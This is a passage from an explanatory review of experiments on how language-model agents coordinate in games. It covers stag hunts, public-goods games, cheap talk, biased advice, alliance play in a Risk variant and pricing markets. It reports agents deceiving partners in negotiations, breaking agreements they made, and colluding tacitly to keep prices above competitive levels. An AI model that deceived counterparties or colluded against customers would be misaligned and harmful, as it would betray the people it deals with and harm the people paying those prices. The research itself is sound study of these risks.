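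When two copies of a model receive identical instructions and choose independently between two options, they can differ at most half the time. The newer models' nearly perfect score at choosing different options therefore means that something distinguished the players. The most likely cue is that the researchers queried one copy as Player 1 and the other as Player 2, which would let both follow a rule such as "Player 1 takes the first option". In Ballestero and colleagues' task, the models had no such numbers, so these results don't show that newer models would do better at it.

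Sinishaw and colleagues did not test people, so we can't tell from their results whether newer models choose what people would. Earlier comparisons suggest that a conflict of interest makes coordination harder for models as well. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of 15 experiments with models and people, includes one in which GPT-4 did worse than people in the battle of the sexes.

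A model that plays well with one copy of itself may not do well in a group. When Sinishaw and colleagues put four to six copies into two teams, most of the smaller models scored below the equilibrium benchmark once they had three options. The researchers left out the two newest models because of the cost. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026) compared models with people in a group game where everybody had the same interests, and found the models' behaviour more volatile.

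## What does talk change between language models?

The habits that let language models make matching choices without communicating are less useful when the better choice is risky or when players prefer different outcomes. Like people, models benefit from talk when their interests align, but messages change their behaviour even in games where, in theory, they have no reason to believe each other.

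### A one-word promise

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, tested language models in a four-player stag hunt. If all four hunt stag, each gets 10 points. If anybody hunts hare, the hare hunters get 3 each and the stag hunters get nothing. Hunting stag is therefore the better choice only if there is more than a 30 per cent chance that all three other players will do so. If the other three decide independently, each must be about 67 per cent likely to hunt stag.

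In one version, each model sent the group a single word before choosing. When the four players were different models, cooperation rose from 0 per cent without messages to 96.7 per cent with them. When the players were two pairs from the same model families, it rose from 52.2 to 100 per cent.

In theory, talk should work well in this game, because a player who chooses hare gets 3 whatever the others do, so nobody has a reason to lie. Nobody had a reason to lie in the Manchester game either, and people there mostly kept their promises. The size of the improvement is less certain, because models in the version with messages were also instructed to choose a word that would help them coordinate with the others, and the silent version had no such instruction.

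Madmoun and Lahlou also tested talk in a game with a conflict of interest. In each round, four players received 20 tokens each and chose how many to put into a shared pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally, so players got back only 0.4 tokens for each one they put in. Players could then spend a token to take three from somebody else. Talk raised contributions from 48 to 71 per cent of the tokens, but average payoffs fell from 184 to 128.

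Madmoun and Lahlou explain that agents who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. Exploitation only moves tokens between players, and larger contributions raise the group's total, so the fall in the average must come from punishment.

With a multiplier of 4, players contributed all their tokens when they could talk and 55 per cent when they couldn't. This multiplier removes the conflict between individual and group interest, because each contributed token returns one token to its contributor and one to each other player. Average payoffs rose only from 458 to 480, which is puzzling, since ten rounds of full contributions would earn each player 800 before any punishment.

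### When one player breaks its promise

In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) added a scripted player to the same stag hunt. This player always said "stag" and then hunted hare. Computer scientists call a participant that may deceive the others "Byzantine". One such player prevents the group from catching a stag, so the informative result is how often the other players hunted stag, which the table shows for each of five rounds.

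| Scripted players | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| One, always hunts hare | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% |
| Two, always hunt hare | 100% | 23% | 30% | 30% | 33% |
| One, hunts hare half the time | 97% | 62% | 50% | 48% | 48% |

Nearly all the models trusted the first promise, and many stopped cooperating once they saw it broken. But some kept hunting stag even though the same player had betrayed them in every round. When one player always hunted hare, the others averaged 1.5 points per round, half of what they would have earned by hunting hare themselves.

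Mixtral and DeepSeek usually switched to hare for good after the first betrayal, while Qwen and Llama usually didn't. In one game, Qwen still chose stag in the fifth round after four failures in a row. In its written reasoning, it described the repeated cooperative words as a possible sign of growing trust. GPT-4o made the opposite mistake in another game. It chose hare in the first round, partly because the players had capitalised "stag" differently, which it read as possible uncertainty.

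When the scripted player hunted hare only half the time, a model could still average 5 points by hunting stag if the other two players reliably did the same, compared with 3 points for hunting hare. The models needed to agree to keep hunting stag even though the scripted player would sometimes hunt hare, but they earned only 2.4 points per round.

These experiments test how models respond to sabotage, because the scripted player gains nothing by lying. It gets 3 points for hunting hare whether or not the others believe it. A player that profits from lying might choose its lies more carefully.

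### Who can hear whom

El Mir and colleagues also limited which messages the players could see. In some games they told the models about the limits, and in others they left out the hidden messages without saying so. No scripted player took part. The table shows how often all four models hunted stag.

| Messages that players see | Models know about the limits | Models don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 70% | 100% |
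| Only those of two neighbours | 5% | 100% |
| Only the central player's, except that the central player sees all | 0% | 80% |

The models cooperated with very little information as long as nothing indicated that any was missing. El Mir and colleagues conjecture that models become cautious when they reason about players whose intentions they can't see. That caution is reasonable in this game because one such player can ruin the hunt for everybody.

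But the wording of the prompts probably explains part of the difference. Models that were told about the limits were also told to consider what unseen players might have said, and asked whether it was safe to cooperate. The other prompt left out this question and the number of players. Even in the first row of the table, where models saw every message in both versions, success rates differed by 30 percentage points. In the earlier games without a scripted player, where models had all the messages and the number of players, all four hunted stag in 77 per cent of rounds.

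### Does talk make models more consistent?

Players can also use messages to predict each other from one round to the next. Lorè and colleagues tested this with four small models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model's network). Two copies of a model played ten rounds of one of four games: the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, Snowdrift (where each player does best by choosing the opposite of the other) or Harmony (where cooperation is always the best choice). The researchers described each game in six ways, for example as a business matter or a social one, and ran 19,200 pairs.

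In half of the games, both agents wrote one sentence before each round and saw each other's sentence before choosing. On average, agents changed their choice from one round to the next 63.8 per cent of the time without messages and 18.9 per cent of the time with them. Of the 96 combinations of model, game and description, 71 became significantly more stable with talk and five, all involving games described as social or team situations, became less stable.

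| Model | Switching without messages | Switching with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94% | 11% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 92% | 18% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 37% | 29% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32% | 17% |

Most of the average improvement comes from Qwen and Granite, which behaved very strangely without messages. They switched actions nearly every round, while an agent choosing at random with fixed probabilities would switch at most half the time. In Harmony, both agents alternated throughout the game in 591 of 600 pairs of Qwen agents, usually in step with each other. Agents in these pairs averaged 2.5 points per round, when steady cooperation would have earned them 5 each.

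Both agents chose the worse option at the same time, so this was not a sensible way of taking turns. Lorè and colleagues note that a tendency to avoid repeating the last choice would produce the same pattern. If so, talk may have interrupted a mechanical habit that larger models don't have. Varying how the prompt presented earlier rounds would help to test this explanation, but the study did not do this.

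Talk reduced switching by 39 percentage points in the stag hunt, 46 in the prisoner's dilemma and 44 in Harmony. It also made agents cooperate more and earn more in all four games. Credible promises can't explain all these results, because in theory promises should help in the stag hunt but be uninformative in the prisoner's dilemma and unnecessary in Harmony.

### Content or just more text?

To measure the messages' effect, Lorè and colleagues replayed decisions from the games with talk, keeping the history the same but changing the latest message or its apparent author. The table shows by how many percentage points each kind of text reduced the expected rate of switching, compared with no message. Negative numbers mean the text increased switching.

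| Text in the prompt | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Agent's own message, shown as the partner's | 13.1 | 5.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Partner's message, shown as the agent's own | 4.4 | 1.3 | −0.5 | −2.1 |
| Unrelated text | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Unrelated text, shown as the partner's | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

For Qwen, both the content and the apparent author of a message mattered. A real message from the partner made its choices more stable, while unrelated text presented as the partner's message made them less stable. Unrelated text not attributed to the partner still had more than half the stabilising effect of a real message. For Falcon, unrelated text stabilised choices as much as a real message did.

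In the replays, the latest message had almost no effect on Gemma or Granite, although talk had reduced Granite's switching by 73.5 percentage points during play. Granite's stability may have come from earlier messages, its own messages, or the choices those messages had already produced. The replays can't separate these explanations because their histories came from games in which the agents had talked throughout.

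In another test, the researchers gave models standard messages that were either cooperative or selfish. A selfish message made Gemma more likely to switch than a cooperative one did if the partner had just cooperated, but less likely if the partner had just refused to cooperate. The models evidently interpreted messages in light of what the partner had done, as a sensible listener would.

### Agreeing on a plan and failing to follow it

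When players prefer different outcomes, they need to settle on one as well as trust each other. Talk doesn't always help models do this. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) found that models playing a repeated battle of the sexes coordinated less overall when they could exchange messages. The finding comes from a reduced number of runs, but it is the opposite of what happened in the experiments with people, where talk improved coordination.

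*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) found much larger benefits from talk in a game with more room for compromise. Two agents buy resources from a shared supply to complete private projects. One project might need three units of wood and two of stone, and earn 50 points. Each agent can send up to five messages before both place their orders at the same time. If their combined orders exceed the supply of any resource, both get nothing for that round.

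The researchers varied how far the agents' goals conflicted. In the most competitive condition, the most the two agents could earn together was half the sum of what each could earn with the whole supply to itself. In the fully compatible condition, both could earn their maximum at once. The table shows results for pairs of copies of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. Efficiency is the pair's joint reward as a share of the highest possible joint reward.

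| Conflict between goals | Efficiency, no talk | Efficiency, talk | Orders within supply, no talk | Orders within supply, talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 18.0% | 63.2% | 21.8% | 69.5% |
| Moderate | 29.0% | 75.3% | 33.0% | 81.2% |
| None | 56.8% | 87.2% | 61.5% | 91.2% |

Talk helped even when the agents' goals conflicted, because both wanted to avoid ordering too much. But pairs in the most competitive condition reached the best joint result in only 33.0 per cent of rounds, up from 7.5 per cent without talk. The arithmetic was not too hard for them, since Yao and colleagues used only problems that each model could solve alone, in one attempt, when it had all the information.

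They identified four problems in how the agents reached and kept a shared understanding:

- **Lost history.** When one agent's memory was wiped after every round, pairs involving GPT-5 mini or Qwen reached the best result less often. Claude did slightly better, perhaps because it used more of the available messages.
- **Sticking to an early plan.** When agents had a workable plan that could be improved, they repeated it unchanged 29 per cent of the time.
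- **Equal splits.** Agents ordered the same amount of a shared resource in 12.5 per cent of rounds, and about half of these rounds fell short of the best result. An equal split is easy to agree on but ignores what each project needs.
- **Forgotten commitments.** Agents agreed on quantities and then ordered something else. A language model that read the conversations found abandoned agreements in 42 per cent of the rounds where the pair ordered too much.

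Because the agents settled on an equal division, a familiar focal point, they didn't have to explain their projects to each other. Those explanations might have revealed a better division.

The forgotten commitments are harder to justify. In some cases, an agent proposed a division, its partner accepted, and the agent then worked out a new order without mentioning its proposal. In others, the agent switched to an order that would earn it more. A self-interested player might break a promise if it gained by doing so, but here an order that exceeded the supply left both agents with nothing.

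Showing each agent the other's projects solved only some of these problems. For pairs of Qwen and GPT-5 mini, efficiency rose from 79.6 to 85.3 per cent, and harmful equal splits became rare. But the agents reached the best joint result no more often than before, abandoned agreements about as often, and repeated an inferior plan twice as often.

Pairs of different models also had an advantage in the competitive condition. Claude and GPT-5 mini reached 79.8 per cent efficiency together, while neither exceeded 68.2 per cent with a copy of itself. This may be because copies tend to pursue the same resources at the same time, much as they choose the same obscure letter when trying to differ. Yao and colleagues did not test pairs of people, so the results don't show whether people would keep their agreements more reliably.

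### Allies who can't both win

In a game that only one player can win, two players may still gain by working together against the others. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu et al., 2026) studied such alliances in a simplified version of the board game *Risk*. Four players fight over 12 territories, and each has a secret goal of controlling two regions. Once per turn, a player can open a private conversation with an opponent. Players can promise to share information, send troops to help or refrain from attacking, but nothing enforces these promises.

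Agents drawn from six models won 22.2 per cent of their games. When the researchers barred an agent from negotiating, its win rate fell to 12.3 per cent. The other three players could still talk to each other, so the drop shows the disadvantage of being left out. It can't show that talk benefits the players as a group, because every game has exactly one winner.

O'Neill and colleagues compared the agents' private reasoning with their messages and found deception in about 20 per cent of negotiations. The rate was 31 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest players. Agents kept about 70 per cent of their agreements. When the researchers told an agent to deceive where necessary, its rate of deception rose from 21 to 83 per cent and its win rate from 22.2 to 32.7 per cent. Telling it to bargain harder raised its win rate almost as much, to 30.9 per cent.

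Forty people also played 82 games, each against three models. They won 41.5 per cent of these games, while models in the same starting positions won 22.0 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well as the people. People promised to send troops far less often than the models did and made simpler deals. They kept 65 per cent of their agreements, which was not significantly different from the models' average, although Gemini kept 78 per cent.

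Theory predicts that players with opposed interests should learn to discount each other's promises. These models did not discount them enough, since an agent could profit by lying to them in most of its negotiations. O'Neill and colleagues changed the instructions for only one agent at a time, so the advantage might disappear if the other players discounted its promises more.

### Advice from a biased model

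Crawford and Sobel's model predicts more exactly how much a biased speaker can reveal. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, gave the sender's role to eight language models. Like the job applicant Sally, each model was given a number between 0 and 1 and did best if the receiver chose a slightly higher one. The study measured how much information the models' 39,569 messages contained, from 0 for none to 1 for full disclosure. The last two columns compare the most informative equilibrium with the language models' average, which leaves out Llama 3.3 because too many of its messages broke the required format.

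| Bias | Distinct messages possible in equilibrium | Information in equilibrium | Information from models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

As theory predicts, models revealed less as their bias grew, but they always revealed far more than any equilibrium allows. People also reveal more than equilibrium allows. The models typically reported the true number plus their bias, so a receiver can recover the true number by subtracting the bias. The results were almost the same whether the prompt stressed honesty or told the model to maximise its own payoff.

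Unlike Sally, the models had no reason to exaggerate further, because the receiver was a statistical program that the researchers fitted to the messages afterwards. It would have corrected any consistent exaggeration. A sender does better with such a receiver by revealing the number than by being vague. The models lost roughly the square of their bias, as Sally would if she could commit to the truth. The experiment therefore doesn't show what models would do if being vague worked better.

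Some of the models could produce the vague messages when Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them how many intervals the equilibrium has. The four reasoning models then named a correct interval in 20 to 99 per cent of their messages, depending on the model and the bias, while the other four almost never did. When the prompt gave more intervals than any equilibrium could have, GPT-5.5 mostly followed the prompt. It may have been applying a familiar formula rather than working out what a strategic sender should say.

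### Claims that can be checked

A receiver who can't tell whether to believe a message may be able to check part of it. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, had one GPT-4.1 agent propose financial trades and another approve or reject them. The first agent attached specific claims, such as whether the trade stayed within a risk limit, and the second checked some of them at random. Because a false claim could bring a penalty, these messages were no longer cheap talk. If one ignores the cost of writing a message, lying doesn't pay when

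chance of detection × (gain from a successful lie + penalty) ≥ gain from a successful lie.

If the penalty is four times the gain, for example, detecting one lie in five is enough.

Bańka and Chudziak report that when trades were close to the limits, approvals fell sharply if proposals lacked checkable claims and recovered when the claims were included, while approvals of bad trades remained rare. Approvals fell partly because their rules made the second agent reject most borderline proposals without such claims.

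## Where does coordination between AI systems help, and where does it harm?

In most of the games so far, coordination affects only the players, so more of it is better. In a market, players can also coordinate at other people's expense. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways in which groups of AI systems can go wrong. Miscoordination means agents fail to cooperate although they have the same goals, like robots that swerve into each other. Conflict means they fail to cooperate because their goals differ, like two players who each insist on their own favourite match. Collusion means they cooperate when they shouldn't, like sellers who together keep prices high. A focal point helps prevent miscoordination and may settle a conflict, but it can also make collusion easier.

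### Why sellers need a focal price

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulates a market in which four sellers offer similar products that cost 1.00 to make. The sellers set their prices simultaneously in every round.

| Prices | Profit per round |
|---|---|
| All charge 1.33 (the Nash equilibrium of a single round) | 0.08 each |
| All charge 2.05 (the best common price for the sellers) | 0.20 each |
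| One charges 1.50, the others 2.05 | 0.34 for the cheaper seller, 0.08 for each of the others |

In a single round, each seller gains by undercutting the others. In repeated play, sellers can hold the price at 2.05 if they expect any cut to send everyone back to 1.33 for good. A seller that cuts to 1.50 gains 0.14 now and loses 0.12 in every later round. If it values each round's profit at *δ* times that of the round before, it does better not to cut when

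0.12 × *δ*/(1 − *δ*) > 0.14,

which requires *δ* to exceed about 0.54. Patient sellers can sustain many other prices above 1.33 in the same way, so they face a problem of equilibrium selection. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers solve this problem without making an agreement.

Sellers can use a legal price cap as a focal point for tacit collusion. In *Price Ceilings as Focal Points for Tacit Collusion*, Knittel and Stango (2003) studied credit cards in the 1980s, when many American states capped interest rates. Lenders that wanted to charge more than the cap would charge the maximum even without colluding, so Knittel and Stango used a statistical model to distinguish this case from one in which lenders charged the maximum even though competition would have kept rates below it. They concluded that tacit collusion at the caps was common in the early 1980s and became harder to sustain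 as the market became national. An earlier version of the study (Knittel and Stango, 2001) reports that well over half of lenders matched their cap. Tacit collusion was more likely where a few lenders dominated the market, and less likely where the cap was higher.

Laboratory experiments have not confirmed this effect. *Price ceilings as focal points?* (2009) found no sign of it. *Collusion through price ceilings?* (2011) tested for it again under conditions chosen to make it as likely as possible, but collusion was no more common with a ceiling than without one. Prices stayed close to the Nash equilibrium in both cases, so there was little collusion for a ceiling to coordinate. Card lenders who faced the same rivals for years may have had a better chance to collude.

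Price endings may also serve as focal points. Lewis (2015), in *Odd Prices at Retail Gasoline Stations*, found that American petrol prices were higher and changed less often in places where more of them ended in odd digits, especially 5 or 9. He controlled for other features of the local markets, but the correlation can't show that the endings caused the higher prices.

### Language models as sellers

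In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds in a similar market. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

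The researchers ran 21 markets with a prompt that warned agents not to undermine profitability, and 21 with a prompt that pointed out that lower prices usually increase sales. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, but the profitability warning led to higher prices, with profits close to a monopolist's.

Fear of a price war explains part of this. Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the markets, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose again. The agent then set substantially higher prices. Agents also tended to follow a rival's price cuts and increases for several rounds, which is consistent with punishing and rewarding each other. The main findings held for the newer GPT-5.2.

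These results explain how agents keep prices high better than how they settle on a particular price. Lee's experiment gives more evidence on how they settle. It used small models from four companies, with reasoning switched off or minimal. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, before they knew anything about their rivals. In most markets with only these two models, prices then fell for a while and stopped, usually at exactly the same price for all four sellers.

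In 4 of the 20 markets with only Gemini sellers, the price stayed at 3.00, which Lee calls a focal-point failure. So few customers bought at this price that each seller earned only about 0.03 per round, less than half the competitive profit. If all four had cut their price to 2.05, each would have earned 0.20. A seller that cut to 2.05 alone would have earned about 0.46 until the others responded. Yet the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no seller had a reason to leave.

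Both experiments also gave agents a price cap, but it was more than twice the best common price, and sellers did not settle there. A cap close to the prices sellers would like to charge would be a better comparison with the card market, but neither experiment tested one.

### Do different sellers compete more?

Two sellers may collude more easily if they use copies of the same model than if they bought their software from different companies. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of difference between sellers, mostly with an openly available DeepSeek model. The table shows how far average prices were above the competitive level.

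| Sellers | DeepSeek | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% | 57% |
| One patient, one interested only in immediate profit | 10% | 36% |
| Two patient, but one can't see its rival's past prices | 7% | 42% |
| One patient, one simple trial-and-error program | 2–8% | – |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% | – |
| Three patient sellers | 36% | – |
| Four patient sellers | 11% | – |
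| Five patient sellers | 3% | – |

Differences in patience and information lowered prices with both models, but GPT-5 mini still charged far more than the competitive price. A difference in model size barely affected DeepSeek's prices, because the larger model set a price and the smaller one learned to follow. The number of sellers needed to prevent collusion also seems to depend on the model. In Lee's market, four Claude sellers charged over 40 per cent more than the competitive price.

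Lee compared markets with one model to markets with several. In the next table, a share of 0 per cent means sellers earned the competitive profit, and 100 per cent means they earned as much as a monopolist would.

| Four sellers | Share of the possible gain from collusion | Average price | Markets that settled, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
| All Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
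| All DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| All GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

A low share doesn't always mean low prices. GPT sellers usually drifted to prices so high that they lost many of their customers. This was worse for both sellers and customers than successful collusion.

Overall, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than uniform ones. The market with one seller of each kind looks much more competitive, but none of the individual mixtures had a statistically significant effect once Lee corrected for testing seven of them. Using models from different companies may therefore do little to protect customers if one model starts with a high price and another follows.

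The seller that keeps prices high may not profit most from them. When Lee paired the models, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and Gemini more than GPT. Gemini started and ended with the highest price, so its rivals could charge a few cents less and take some of its customers. A regulator that penalised only the seller with the highest price would miss the sellers that profited most.

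Evidence from real markets concerns other kinds of software. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024), which found that where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Some airlines have begun to use generative AI for pricing, according to Fish and colleagues, but Keppo and colleagues think it is too early for large-scale public data on the effects.

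### When agents should do different things

Agents that share a power supply or a computer network need to avoid all using it at once. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) tested this with groups of three or four language models. In each round, every agent decided whether to request one unit of a limited resource. The agents that made requests won if the total stayed within the supply. Otherwise, the system overloaded and the agents that had held back won. The agents knew the size of the group, the supply and the recent demand, but couldn't communicate.

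With four agents and two units, larger models overloaded the system in 72.5 per cent of rounds and smaller models in 53.8 per cent. Agents that each tossed a fair coin would overload it in 31.25 per cent.

The coin toss is a demanding benchmark, however, because the payoffs encourage agents to make more requests than that. Suppose the other three agents each request a unit with probability *p*. A request wins if at most one of them also makes one, and holding back wins only if all three do. An agent is willing to randomise if these chances are equal:

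(1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)² = *p*³.

This gives a *p* of about 0.65, and the system overloads in 57 per cent of rounds. The smaller models did about as well as this equilibrium, and only the larger ones did clearly worse. If the agents took turns in two pairs, they would never overload the system, and each would win half the time, compared with 28 per cent in the equilibrium. But they would need a way to decide which pair goes first, and the game gave them no cue for this.

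Mori and Johnson suggest that similar models see the same pattern in recent demand and act on it together. If *ρ* is the correlation between any two agents' requests, the variance of total demand among *N* agents is

*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*].

With four agents, a correlation of 0.2 would increase the variance by 60 per cent. But in groups of three agents with the same personality prompt, the correlations were close to zero. The "optimists" overloaded the system in 89 per cent of rounds, mainly because they all made requests nearly all the time. "Risk-averse" agents overloaded it in only 25 per cent. Agents that share a habit can therefore cause crowding even if they don't change their behaviour at the same moment.

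The comparison between larger and smaller models is weak, because the runs also differed in personality prompts and in how the researchers added randomness. The figure of 72.5 per cent is also hard to reconcile with another result. An overload takes at least three requests, so at that rate the average agent must have contributed to an overload in at least 54 per cent of rounds. Yet Mori and Johnson put 19 of the 20 agents from their experiments with four large models in a category that averaged 21 per cent.

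Crowding is a reasonable concern because copies of a model often gave the same answer even when rewarded for differing. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* also cites field evidence from Cao and colleagues (2026) that access to generative AI has led to algorithmic monoculture in cryptocurrency markets. If many investors rely on the same imperfect signal, prices become less informative. Similar trades are not necessarily harmful, though, so researchers would need to study the quality of prices as well as the similarity of trades.

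### Whose standard of fairness?

When agents represent different parties, they may all want a deal and still disagree about which deal is fair. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny and colleagues (2021) show that learning methods designed to produce cooperation can fail in such cases, because each agent may be willing to cooperate only on terms that fit its own standard of fairness.

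Suppose two firms' agents negotiate over a shared warehouse. One plan would earn the first firm 6 and the second firm 2, while another would earn them 3 each. Without a deal, neither firm earns anything. The first firm's agent looks for the largest total, and the second firm's agent looks for equal shares.

| | Largest total | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| **Largest total** | 6, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Equal shares** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

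This is a battle of the sexes in which the options are standards of fairness. If both agents used the same standard, both firms would be better off than with no deal. But the firms would disagree about which standard to adopt, because choosing the largest total gives the first firm 3 more and the second 1 less.

The firms might find it easier to agree before they knew their roles. If each expected to be in the first firm's position half the time, choosing the outcome with the largest total would earn each of them 4 on average, compared with 3 from equal shares. A firm that always expected to be in the second position would still prefer equal shares. An agreed standard therefore tends to favour whoever usually holds the role it rewards, and that party has the most reason to propose it early. The parties must also agree on what to measure, since people who bargained over lottery tickets sometimes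 divided the tickets equally and sometimes the expected winnings.

Stastny and colleagues propose agents that can follow more than one standard. In their experiments, such agents cooperated significantly more often, but they can be exploited. If the first firm knows that the second firm's agent will accept either plan, it can send an agent that accepts only the plan with the largest total. If both firms send agents that insist on different plans, they again reach no deal. Stastny and colleagues conclude that adaptable agents can't remove this trade-off between avoiding exploitation and cooperating reliably.

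Using AI doesn't necessarily make the parties' standards more alike. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* cites a bargaining study by Imas and colleagues (2025), who found no evidence that interactions through AI were more alike than interactions between people.

### Can designers prevent harmful coordination?

The simplest way to prevent collusion is to tell agents not to collude. When Keppo and colleagues gave two patient GPT-5 mini sellers this instruction, average prices fell from 57 per cent above the competitive level to 29 per cent below it. But firms have little reason to instruct their agents this way, and regulators might not be able to check whether they had done so.

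A ban may also fail in other markets. *Institutional AI* (2026) studies firms that choose how much of each product to sell, instead of setting prices. According to Lee's summary, telling models not to collude didn't reduce collusion, while outside enforcement did. In an earlier version of this market, models often divided the products between them, and each firm gave up the product its rival could make more cheaply. Firms can tell from the difference in costs which product to give up, much as players can tell from nearness which disc to claim. A firm can also have an ordinary business reason to specialise in what it makes cheaply, which may be why a general ban on collusion has less effect here.
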